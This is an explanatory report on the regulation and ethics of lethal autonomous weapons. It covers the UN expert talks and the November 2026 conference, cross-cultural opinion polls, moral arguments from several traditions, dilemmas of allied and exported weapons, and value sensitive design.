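Votes in the UN General Assembly are the broadest measure of state opinion, because nearly every state can vote and none has a veto. In December 2023, 152 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons and four voted against, including Russia and India. China abstained and the United States voted in favour. The 2025 resolution passed by 164 votes to six, but this time the United States voted against, along with Russia and Israel. Such resolutions mainly call for more consultation and are not binding, so a vote in favour is weak evidence that a state would accept limits on its own weapons.

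### From a shared definition to a shared design

On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts agreed on elements for an international instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding. The group's report, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technology that together can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

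The important word in the definition is "capable". According to a United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained on the closing day that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. A truck-hunting drone whose crew normally approves every shot would therefore count if it could also attack without them. He also distinguished between a category of targets and a particular group that the attackers have picked out themselves. A drone sent to destroy any military trucks it finds falls inside the definition, but one sent after a single identified convoy may fall outside it.

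According to EJIL: Talk!, the definition may also be too broad. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire. Under a literal reading, any sensor that might supply data for such an attack could count as part of an autonomous weapon, and lawyers would then have to review it as one.

The December 2025 rolling text, from which the September elements grew, shows what the states were asking engineers to do. Some of its duties concern the machine itself:

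- The system must not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, for example by learning during the operation.
- People must be able to deactivate it in good time, "and/or" it must destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Its interface should be understandable, and its developers should reduce unintended bias in the data.

The "and/or" matters for the drone that loses its radio link. Nobody could call it off, but it might still satisfy the second duty by destroying itself an hour later.

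Other duties fall on the people who use the weapon. They may not direct it at civilians, or use it at all if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. A human has to assess the legal obligations, and states have to train personnel and investigate possible violations of the law. These duties apply regardless of the software's design, but a badly designed system can make them impossible to fulfil. For instance, investigators need records, but the December text required investigations without mentioning logs. A draft from July 2026 added a traceability requirement.

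Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements belong to both groups. If a commander decides that a drone may search ten square kilometres for 20 minutes, the drone needs software to enforce those limits after launch.

The draft is worded more firmly on use than on design. It prohibits attacks on civilians outright, but mostly uses "should" where it calls on states to ensure the technical measures. It also requires that its rules be "taken into account" in design, so a designer could consider a rule and then decide against it.

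### What the drafters took out

One of the strictest limits disappeared during 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes that the July draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The paper's example is a civilian bus that carries troops temporarily, then returns to carrying passengers before the weapon strikes. A restriction to objectives by nature would have kept the bus off the target list and been fairly easy to build in.

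The draft also lacked a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC wanted to prohibit any such weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. Even at a defended base at night, which an army might offer as a realistic exception, the base's own medics and surrendering attackers would depend on the machine recognising them.

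At the final session, several delegations asked to restore a limit on the number of engagements, which had also been removed from the draft. Delegations also disagreed about testing. A United Nations transcript records one delegation asking to restore "realistic" before "simulations" and to add a qualifier such as "adequately" before "predictable" and "explainable". No complex system is perfectly predictable, so the qualifier makes sense, but it also lets each government decide how much unpredictability to accept.

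Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and fundamental changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also said that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but called it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### How "meaningful human control" lost its place

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised "meaningful human control" in 2013. The phrase caught on because few people would argue against it and because diplomats could support it before settling what it required. That vagueness later became a problem because control might mean approving each target, being able to stop an attack, or choosing limits before launch, and a weapon could meet one of these standards but not the others.

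The United States preferred the phrase in its own directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment". The 2019 guiding principles referred to human responsibility and "human-machine interaction". By December 2025 the UN draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the final session, the chair proposed "control and human judgement", and the September report used that wording.

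The new wording changes the meaning. In the older phrase, "human" describes both judgement and control, but in the new one it describes only judgement, so a timer or a software boundary could more easily count as the control. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, Israel welcomed the change because the older wording suggested that someone had to control the weapon continuously. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only part of what keeps a weapon lawful, and that human judgement is the critical part. Greece preferred the original but accepted the new phrase because the accompanying text made clear that humans exercise the control.

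Singapore objected to a related proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It gave the example of air defence, where missiles may arrive within seconds and a person has no time to intervene usefully. This is a good objection to requiring human approval for every shot, but it is weaker for a drone that searches a town for hours, because an operator would often have time to stop it.

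The ICRC took a position between the two camps. Its delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. To control those effects, people need limits on targets, time and area, and the ICRC wanted these limits to be compulsory. Canada replied that such measures depend on context and that states are not obliged to apply all of them together.

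Türkiye then joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgement" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Campaigners still use the older phrase, "meaningful control". Stop Killer Robots (2026) told delegates in March that responsibility is only meaningful if people have meaningful control over the weapon, and the ICRC used the phrase again after the November conference.

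### The conference of November 2026

The Convention's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

Counts of supporters vary because they measure different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) found that 130 states had at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument and 76 supported negotiating from the experts' text. Seventy of those 76 were parties to the Convention, a majority of the Convention's parties. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, though Jurist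 describes them as supporting one or being open to negotiating one.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. According to Jurist, most participating governments held that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Austria had argued in September that another round of discussion would settle nothing and that separate national interpretations could undermine the law.

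The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing law was enough. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting, records Russia's delegate repeating the demand that each state choose its own form of human control and claiming that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. More accurate weapons might spare civilians, which is a reason to test the claim but does not justify exempting the weapons from shared limits.

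China did not take either side as openly. At the same meeting it supported developing rules within the Convention and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, a request that also protects China's own veto, since the body works by consensus. European governments were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted a binding protocol, while Britain asked for a new mandate that would preserve the consensus reached in September. Türkiye had said that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

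The last session ran past 4 a.m. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal meetings and that negotiators spent hours on a few words, including "negotiate". AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries rejected that word and settled for "elaborate".

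The parties agreed by consensus to give the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. The group must draft its provisions and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, which the parties have not yet agreed. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the agreement a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that it was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

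Both descriptions are fair. The mandate keeps the United States, Russia and China in the same talks, and rules that left out the main weapons makers would not cover many of the most advanced weapons. But because decisions require consensus, any of those states can weaken the text again or block a protocol in 2028. Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare a process outside the Convention. Supporters of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty took that route with some success, although the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty.

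### Which values could go into every weapon

No major power's stated values conflict with giving an autonomous weapon an off switch, limits on where and how long it operates, a mission it cannot rewrite, and target categories that exclude civilians. These features serve values that governments already endorse, such as protecting civilians, lawful command and reliability. Armies also have selfish reasons to want them, because a drone that strays or rewrites its orders may attack its own side. That self-interest probably does more than the diplomatic texts to ensure that armies keep these features.

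States agree much less once they have to set specific numbers. They can agree to limit how long a drone may search without deciding whether the limit is ten minutes or six hours. The ICRC's delegate noted that the draft measures set no maximum area or time. An engineer could therefore build the same timer for every country, and each country could set the limit so long that it protected hardly anyone.

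Nations are further from agreeing on what human control, humanity and proportionality require. Every government can endorse these values because the texts do not specify who must be able to stop an attack, what a machine must not do under the principle of humanity, or how many civilian deaths are excessive. Nations seemed closer to agreeing on reducing bias when the Political Declaration and the UN draft both included it, but the American strategy of 2026 has put that agreement in doubt.

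Governments remain divided over whether autonomous weapons may target people. The ICRC blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renews the call for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. A firm could follow that advice by building a weapon that attacks only tanks and radars, but several governments would see its inability to target people as a defect.

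## How far do cultures differ over armed machines, and whose values should count?

In most countries polled, more people oppose weapons that kill without a person's approval than support them. Opinions vary much more within countries than between them, and many people change their minds once they believe that the machine makes fewer mistakes than a human would. These opinions don't settle what a weapon should do, because a majority can be wrong and the people a weapon threatens usually live outside the country that builds it.

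### What people tell pollsters

The widest polls come from Ipsos, which ran them for campaigners against autonomous weapons. In Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), 61% of 20,505 adults across 28 countries opposed these weapons and 21% supported them. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* (2019) had almost the same averages, with large gaps between countries. In that poll, 78% of Turks and 74% of South Koreans were against, while half of Indians and 41% of Israelis were in favour. The Defense Post's *Opposition to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Remains Strong* reports that India was the only country in the 2021 poll where supporters outnumbered opponents.

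A hostile neighbour does not by itself explain the pattern, since South Koreans and Israelis both have one. The answers are also hard to interpret because the questions did not describe a specific battle. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka point out in *Algorithmic Aversion?* that such polls may reflect a general dislike of war as well as of autonomous weapons.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) covers a wider range of systems. In January 2026, its survey asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries (Britain, China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan and the United States) to rate six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

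The autonomous defence system came last in all nine countries, but its average score fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. Ipsos found much stronger opposition. The wording probably explains part of the difference, because a system that defends against enemy "units" may make respondents think of tanks rather than people. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which came between the two surveys, may explain some of the rest.

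### Nations, or the people in them?

Jungherr and colleagues also found that differences between countries accounted for about 5% of the variation in support for the six uses, so nationality is a poor guide to a person's views on them. Respondents who believed that AI benefits society were much more favourable, and those more willing to use military force were somewhat more favourable. Accounting for such attitudes reduced the variation between countries by 48%. Countries therefore differ partly because some have more people who hold these attitudes.

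The 5% figure covers all six uses together, so national differences over autonomous killing alone could be larger. The sample also left out India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and all of Africa and Latin America. India's results in the Ipsos polls suggest that a wider sample would find bigger national differences.

Views also differ by age and profession. In Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, based on a 2017 poll, 41% of Americans under 35 supported the weapons, compared with 28% of those aged 50 to 64. Among machine-learning researchers in a 2021 survey, 58% strongly opposed others in their field working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. A government that says it is building "the nation's values" into a weapon has therefore chosen some citizens' values over others'.

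Culture may matter in ways that these questions miss. In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States about the stories they associate with armed machines. Stories from English-language popular culture were familiar in all four countries, but the researchers also found distinct stories in India and Japan. Respondents were generally uncertain and knew little about the subject, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single percentage.

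Clancy, Bode and Zhu (2023) propose a cultural psychology of weaponised AI that would study norms more than values. They argue that people's stated values predict their behaviour rather poorly, and that groups within one culture often hold different values. Norms are easier to observe because they concern conduct that other people reward or punish. In one example, respondents would choose between a program that is 75% accurate and can explain 25% of its decisions and one that is 95% accurate and can explain 5%. They would then say how far their friends, family and coworkers would agree. The article is a research plan with no results, but it suggests asking officers what they expect other officers to do about a doubtful target, since the answer may predict their behaviour better than how highly they rate human life.

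### What changes people's minds

In 2016 Michael Horowitz, who later worked on the American directive on autonomous weapons, published an experiment in which opposition to such weapons weakened when they offered a military advantage. *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, objected that his scenarios left out moral concerns and unwanted side effects, and argued that he had measured when people will set their conscience aside at an expert's invitation. Horowitz replied on the same blog, in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), that his point was that opposition depends on context, and that he had never set out to measure attitudes in isolation.

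Rosendorf and colleagues tested moral concerns alongside practical ones. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-backed force fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The commander could use either a drone flown by a pilot or one that chose its own target to strike a suspected training camp in a village. When they gave no information about accuracy, only 7% of respondents preferred the autonomous drone.

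Other respondents were told that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and their odds of choosing the autonomous one were twice as high. The odds rose another tenfold when respondents were told that the piloted drone was modestly more likely to make that mistake. These figures imply that support for the autonomous drone rose from 7% to roughly 13% and then to about 60%. A larger gap in accuracy made little further difference. Telling people that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths did not increase support.

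Much of the dislike therefore seems to come from a belief that autonomous drones make more mistakes. A separate sample of 300 Americans guessed, on average, that the autonomous drone had a 55% risk of picking the wrong target, compared with 37% for the piloted one. But people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone, so beliefs about accuracy don't fully explain the dislike.

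The pattern extends beyond the United States. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues studied opinion in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of mistakes, although overall support for autonomous weapons was higher in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

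In a Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions changed when people thought another country was working on them. The common argument that uncrewed weapons spare soldiers' lives may persuade fewer people than governments expect. *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone et al., 2025) found that in Italy, Poland and Germany, removing the physical risk to soldiers made no significant difference to support for drone strikes compared with traditional operations.

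If people care most about accuracy, whoever supplies the accuracy figures has much influence over public consent. The figures in the experiments were assumed to be true, but in a real war they would come mostly from the manufacturer and the armed forces.

### Agreeing on a value, disagreeing on the design

People who share a value can also want engineers to do different things. Wyatt and Galliott (2021) looked for such differences in *An Empirical Examination of the Impact of Cross-Cultural Perspectives*. They did so because value sensitive design, which works values into a technology from the start, often assumes that some values are universal. They sent a 33-question survey to about 132 scholars and policymakers, mostly in the Asia-Pacific, and received 48 replies, including 10 from Australia, 10 from the United States and 20 from Southeast Asia.

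One question asked respondents to rank who should bear responsibility when an autonomous system works within its specifications but mistakenly attacks a civilian vehicle. About 57% put the manufacturer in their top three, 56% the designer and 47% the commander who ordered the system into use. Australians tended to blame the makers, and none put the commander first. About two-thirds of Indonesians and Singaporeans had the commander in their top three. Politicians were in the top three for 75% of Singaporeans, 67% of Indonesians, 44% of Americans and 30% of Australians.

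These figures are weak evidence of national differences. The 20 Southeast Asian respondents were spread over several countries, so 75% of the Singaporeans may mean three people out of four, and the gap between the Americans and the Australians is only one or two people. The respondents were also highly educated specialists, and most were men. Wyatt and Galliott acknowledge the small sample and add that the answers may reflect local law, since some countries place more of the legal burden on manufacturers than others.

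Their explanation of why such differences would matter is more convincing than the numbers. If an Australian team and an Indonesian team both promised an accountable weapon, the Australians might invest in quality control and technical standards so that the manufacturer can answer for failures, while the Indonesians might concentrate on training and supervising commanders. Both teams could truthfully claim to have built in accountability, yet each could find the other's weapon unaccountable.

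Similarly, no respondent thought that military or government transparency was unimportant, but only Australians and one Belgian ranked openness to oversight by non-governmental organisations first or second among six ways of achieving it.

### What a car experiment can't show about war

The best-known study of machine ethics across cultures, the Moral Machine experiment, is about self-driving cars. Its website, built at the MIT Media Lab, showed visitors a car that could not avoid killing someone and asked whom it should spare. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, based on about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries that included Japan and Taiwan.

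The experiment is good evidence that moral preferences about machines can vary by region, but it provides very little evidence about weapons. Everyone at risk in the game was a bystander or a passenger, whereas a soldier may lawfully kill some people and must spare others because of what they are doing. Players also knew exactly who would die, while a drone's operators have to guess. And pedestrians don't study a car's rules to defeat them, whereas an unscrupulous enemy would start putting children in its trucks if a drone spared any vehicle with a child inside.

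The visitors also did not represent their countries. They were volunteers with internet access, and many were young, male and university-educated. They never had to weigh the life of a soldier from their own country against that of a foreign civilian, the comparison where a nation's values probably matter most in war.

### From what people want to what a weapon should do

Suppose a pollster did ask that question, and found that the average citizen valued one soldier from home as much as five foreign civilians. An engineer could put that number into a targeting program, but it would still only measure what people prefer. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) calls inferring a moral rule from such preferences the naturalistic fallacy. Its simplest example is the argument that few people are honest, so dishonesty is ethical.

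The argument would be valid with the added premise that machines ought to follow the values people actually hold, but that premise is hard to accept because whole societies have condoned slavery. Leaving out objectionable preferences doesn't avoid the problem either. Kim and colleagues note that the Moral Machine's scenarios did not include race or ethnicity. This kept some prejudice out of the results, but it was an ethical choice that the data could not have justified.

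They still give observation a job. In their method an ethical principle sets a condition that an action must meet, and facts show whether the action meets it. One of their principles asks whether a plan could still work if everyone with the same reasons followed it. They write it like this:

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

Here *a* is the person with the plan, C is that person's reasons, and A is the action. P means "it is physically possible that", and the diamond means "*a* can rationally believe that". The plan passes only if *a* can rationally believe that everyone with these reasons could act on them while *a* does too and the reasons still hold.

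An army that plans to raise a white flag and then open fire fails this test, because the trick works only if the enemy trusts white flags, and the enemy would stop trusting them if every army did the same. The principle supplies the test, but researchers can study how soldiers react to repeated tricks. Surveys can likewise help designers learn how people in a particular region show that they are surrendering, which designers need to know. But no survey can establish that a weapon should spare people who surrender.

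Kim and colleagues' principle of autonomy fits war less well. It forbids actions that interfere with other people's ethical plans without their consent, and killing someone interferes with nearly all of that person's plans. It allows interference with unethical plans, but in most wars each side thinks the other's plans are unethical. International humanitarian law avoids this difficulty by holding both sides to the same rules, whoever has the better cause.

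Polls can also matter for democratic reasons. The missing moral premise could be that a government should not field a weapon most of its citizens reject. That would give citizens a veto, but it wouldn't make the weapons they accept right or give a vote to the people those weapons might hit.

### Does killing by machine violate dignity?

Some opponents think that killing by machine would be wrong even if the machine never made a mistake. Rosendorf and colleagues summarise their argument that an algorithm reduces a person to a data point and does not understand what killing means. A soldier might look at a target and decide not to shoot, but a person targeted by an algorithm has nobody to appeal to. These opponents object to how the decision is made, so better sensors would not resolve their objection.

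Critics reply that the concept is vague and that it may make no difference to the victim who or what does the killing. They add that human soldiers often fall short of the standard too, and that fewer mistaken deaths would outweigh any indignity. Ordinary weapons are a further problem for the argument, because an artillery shell has no conception of death either, and the gunner may never see the people it kills.

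A defender of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner at least chose that place and accepted that people there would die. But a commander who releases a drone over ten square kilometres makes the same kind of choice, only much less specifically. The dignity argument is therefore more persuasive the less anyone has thought about the particular people under attack. It is a strong objection to a weapon that spends hours searching a town for people who match a profile, but a weak one to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

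Most Americans do not seem to base their unease on human dignity. In another survey by Rosendorf and colleagues, with 1,037 respondents, 71% saw no difference in human dignity between piloted and autonomous drones, although 41% thought that being killed by a computer program was less ethical. People more concerned about dignity were more likely to prefer the pilot, but that preference weakened when the autonomous drone was more accurate. The dignity argument could still be right, since a majority can overlook a real wrong, but campaigners can't cite public opposition as proof that people share their view of dignity.

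### Older writers on the same question

People usually make the dignity argument in the language of European philosophy and human rights law. Writers in other traditions have dealt with related questions about what a killer must see, feel or intend.

In the *Mencius*, a Confucian work from about the fourth century BCE, a king sees a frightened ox on its way to sacrifice and orders his servants to use a sheep instead. Mencius tells him that he spared the ox because he had seen it and had not seen the sheep. Elsewhere Mencius says that a person without compassion is not human. On this view a machine lacks the compassion that might stop a person from killing, but a drone pilot thousands of kilometres away may be almost as detached from the target as the king was from the sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, gave more practical rules, saying that a true king's army does not kill the old and weak,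 trample crops or take captive those who submit.

Islamic writers on war stressed rules of conduct and intention. The jurist Malik ibn Anas recorded the instructions of Abu Bakr, the first caliph, to a commander leaving for Syria, which forbid killing women, children and the infirm elderly. In the eighth century, al-Shaybani considered catapults, which hit soldiers and children indiscriminately. He allowed attackers to use them on an enemy town even with children inside, but if the enemy sheltered behind Muslim children, he required the attackers to aim at the fighters. An autonomous weapon has no intention, so a jurist reasoning this way would have to ask what the person who launched it was aiming at. A commander who did not know which targets the weapon would select might struggle to answer.

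Indian texts contain both restraint and ruthlessness. The *Laws of Manu* forbid poisoned, barbed or burning weapons, and forbid striking someone who is asleep, disarmed, badly wounded or pleading with joined palms. The *Arthashastra*, a manual of statecraft, recommends secret poisons, but also tells a conqueror to spare those who surrender or throw down their arms. The epic *Mahabharata* describes something like an autonomous weapon. Once released, the Narayana weapon attacks every warrior who resists and spares all who put down their arms and climb off their chariots. Soldiers can benefit from this rule only if they know it, and Krishna saves the army by explaining it to them.

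In 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the continent's main human rights treaty, stated that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control. The South African lawyer Christof Heyns had argued in a 2013 UN report that a person should make any decision to use lethal force and bear responsibility for the lives lost. Some southern African thinkers would add an argument from ubuntu, the idea that a person is a person through other people. If taking a life is an act between members of a human community, a machine cannot properly do it.

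These texts do not show what people in each region believe today. India's classical texts include strict rules about whom a warrior may strike, yet India had the highest support for autonomous weapons in the 2019 Ipsos poll. Quoting only the gentle passages would also mislead, since al-Shaybani accepted the deaths of children in a besieged town. Still, all these traditions protect at least some people who cannot fight or have stopped fighting, basing this on compassion, divine command, a warrior's honour or human fellowship.

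### Whose values should count?

Gabriel and Ghazavi ask who has the right to choose the principles in an AI system when people hold competing values. One answer is that each nation's values should govern its own weapons, because its government answers to its citizens, its soldiers take the risks, and no world authority can legitimately choose for it. But foreign villagers living near a target never voted for that government. Defenders of this view can fairly reply that the laws of war, which the state has accepted, protect foreigners. In saying so, however, they accept that national values may operate only within limits that the nation didn't set alone.

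The surveys don't support the claim that each nation's values are right for that nation, which a relativist might make to resist this concession. Two nations can disagree and one of them can still be mistaken. Relativism is also awkward for a state under attack, because if its neighbour's values permit bombing towns, a consistent relativist cannot say that the neighbour is doing wrong.

Another proposal is a minimum standard that binds every state, such as never attacking civilians or people who have surrendered. Wyatt and Galliott raise the serious difficulty that teams can agree on a value and still build different weapons. They suggest that industry and professional bodies promote broad values while designers work to standards that vary with their culture and their users. This would be easy to adopt, but it doesn't solve the accountability problem they raise.

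A better reply is to write the minimum as checkable rules, such as never attacking a person who has surrendered. The older texts make it harder to dismiss that rule as a Western invention. But a short list of prohibitions leaves most design choices open, including how certain a machine must be before it attacks.

Governments could instead look for what the American philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people with different beliefs support the same rules for their own reasons. For example, a Confucian might spare prisoners out of compassion and a Muslim because of Abu Bakr's instructions. *Conflict Contestable Military AI*, an essay on the values in allied systems, argues that this approach is weak in practice because states competing for an advantage have little incentive to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. The UN talks, where any state can block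 a text, are evidence of this.

Rawls would say that a bargain becomes a consensus only when states believe in the rule and keep it even when they could profit from breaking it. Until then, they keep it only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. By that standard, many states have something close to a consensus against deliberately killing prisoners, even if their armies sometimes do so. Their agreement on human control of weapons looks more like a bargain, because they agreed on the words while openly disagreeing about what they mean.

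The remaining option is to leave contested decisions to people. Critics can say that this only moves the disagreement from the software to the officer on duty, who may be tired, frightened or prejudiced. Machines might also do better. An officer has no time to decide anything when missiles are incoming, but this matters less because hardly anyone disputes that a ship may shoot them down. In other cases, an officer can notice something that no designer foresaw, and can explain the decision afterwards. One officer's bad judgement also affects fewer people than the same bad judgement copied into a thousand drones. A government would still have to say which decisions are contested, and it may be tempted to leave out the ones it finds inconvenient.

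These proposals work better together. A shared minimum set of rules can apply to every weapon, each nation can add stricter limits, and people can decide the cases that neither covers. This gives national values a role without letting a nation vote to remove protections for foreigners. Governments will still disagree over how much belongs in the minimum, but they would be arguing about particular rules.

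### Allies with different limits

Suppose two allies share a targeting network. One requires a person to approve every attack, while the other lets its drones attack military trucks inside a set area without approval. The stricter ally's radar detects a truck, and the network passes the location to the other ally's drone, which destroys the truck. The stricter ally's radar made the attack possible, but none of its officers approved it.

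Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, warns that allies with different ethical limits may field their systems under different legal authorisations and rules of engagement, which could leave them unable to operate together. She also expects resentment if some countries contribute fewer capabilities because of their ethical standards, since their allies may feel that those countries are not taking an equal share of the risk to life. Wyatt and Galliott note that even Australia, Britain and the United States, which share a language and similar values, differ in how they train soldiers to think about force and in their legal requirements for testing new weapons.

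The allies could apply the stricter rule to everyone, which is simple to program, but the more permissive ally may refuse if it believes that waiting for approval will get its soldiers killed. They could give each country's drones their own settings. That respects national law, but the permissive ally's drones could still use the stricter ally's radar data to attack without approval. Or they could attach conditions to the data, so that a person must approve any attack based on a location from the stricter ally's radar.

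The last option comes closest to respecting both countries' values, but it has drawbacks. When data on one target comes from several sensors, the software must track which country supplied which data and apply the strictest condition. It must also record who approved the attack. In a fast battle, the more permissive ally may stop using data that comes with conditions, and both armies would then know less about what they are shooting at.

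The 2008 convention banning cluster munitions already deals with a similar problem. It lets its members fight alongside countries that use these weapons, but members may not use them themselves, or expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is theirs alone. Allies could adopt a similar rule for autonomous attacks. Some citizens of the stricter country would call that hypocrisy, and the rule would indeed let their army benefit from attacks it would not make itself. But the alternative may be to leave the alliance's operations altogether, and the country would then lose its influence over how its allies fight.

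### A weapon sold abroad

Suppose a country builds the truck-hunting drone with a 20-minute search limit and a target list of military vehicles, then sells it to a government fighting rebels who ride motorcycles. The buyer wants a six-hour limit and motorcycles on the list, though farmers, nurses and schoolteachers in the buyer's country ride motorcycles too. If the buyer can change both settings, the drone will no longer reflect the seller's values after delivery.

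The seller could lock the drone's settings. The buyer may object that it is a sovereign state, that its own people are dying, and that it cannot depend on a weapon whose limits a foreign company controls. It could also buy elsewhere. Wyatt and Galliott point out that Russia and China have both exported advanced weapons beyond their traditional spheres of influence. The seller can answer that the buyer is free to refuse the drone, and that respecting another state's choices does not oblige anyone to arm it. Losing the sale to a less careful competitor may save nobody, but the seller is still responsible for what it supplies.

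Locks don't preserve every value when a drone is sold abroad. The classifier may still misjudge the buyer's local vehicles, even if the drone keeps to the 20 minutes. It may also be unclear who is accountable. If the seller expects the manufacturer to answer for errors and the buyer expects the commander to, the designers may see no need to record what the commander approved. After a mistaken attack, investigators would then have no evidence against anyone, even though each country's system is sensible on its own.

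The seller and buyer would therefore have to agree on who can change the target list and time limit, who tests the classifier on local vehicles, who keeps the logs and who may read them. Members of the Arms Trade Treaty must already refuse exports that they know would be used to attack civilians, and must assess the risk of serious violations of international humanitarian law. To meet these duties properly, a government would have to examine both the drone as built and the settings the buyer could change.

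## How do designers turn a value into a requirement?

Somebody has to pick a number for a drone's search limit before a buyer and a seller can argue about it. Value sensitive design, a method for building values into a technology from the start, gives designers a way to pick such numbers deliberately. Batya Friedman, an American computer scientist, and Peter Kahn, a psychologist, developed it in the 1990s for ordinary software. Other researchers have since applied it to wind farms, care robots and weapons.

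### Three investigations that repeat

Designers usually begin with a conceptual investigation, in which they work out whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. The method's website, *About VSD*, distinguishes direct from indirect stakeholders. Ilse Verdiesen, a Dutch army major who applied the method to autonomous weapons in an essay for a student contest, explains that direct stakeholders use the technology, while indirect stakeholders are people whose lives it changes. These terms fit weapons badly, because a farmer killed by a drone counts as only an indirect stakeholder.

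In the empirical investigation, designers use interviews, surveys, experiments or observation to find out what these people think and do. For the truck-hunting drone, they might ask farmers how workers travel to the fields and watch how carefully operators read a screen when they are tired. In the technical investigation, designers study which of the machine's features help or hinder a value, and create new features where necessary.

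*Value Sensitive Design*, by the method's founders, recommends going through the three investigations repeatedly. Suppose engineers discover that jamming cuts off the drone's video for the last minute of its flight. An operator then can't follow a rule that requires seeing the target just before impact, so the team has to return to the conceptual question of what checking a target means when nobody can see it.

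### From a missile console to a primer

In 2006, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, published an early example of applying values to the design of a weapon. She examined the control screen for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight. According to Verdiesen, Cummings considered human welfare a core value for engineers who develop weapons, and considered distinction and proportionality the most important legal principles for the design.

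The designers had to decide how much of the retargeting to leave to software. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain split the controller's decision into steps and considered how far to automate each one. Their scale ran from 1, where the computer gives no help, to 10, where it acts alone and ignores the human. They recommended a high level of automation for finding missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, because a single strike could involve 128 missiles, far too many for a person to check. They were more cautious about automating the final choice of missile, because a controller might have information the software lacked, such as an intelligence report that another target would soon appear.

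The designers then tested two paper mock-ups of the screen on 64 engineering students. One showed only the data, and the other also highlighted suggested missiles. More automation did not necessarily improve performance, and they kept automation to a minimum for retargeting decisions. The students weren't missile controllers and no lives were at risk, so the test is better evidence about how people read a screen than about how they judge an attack.

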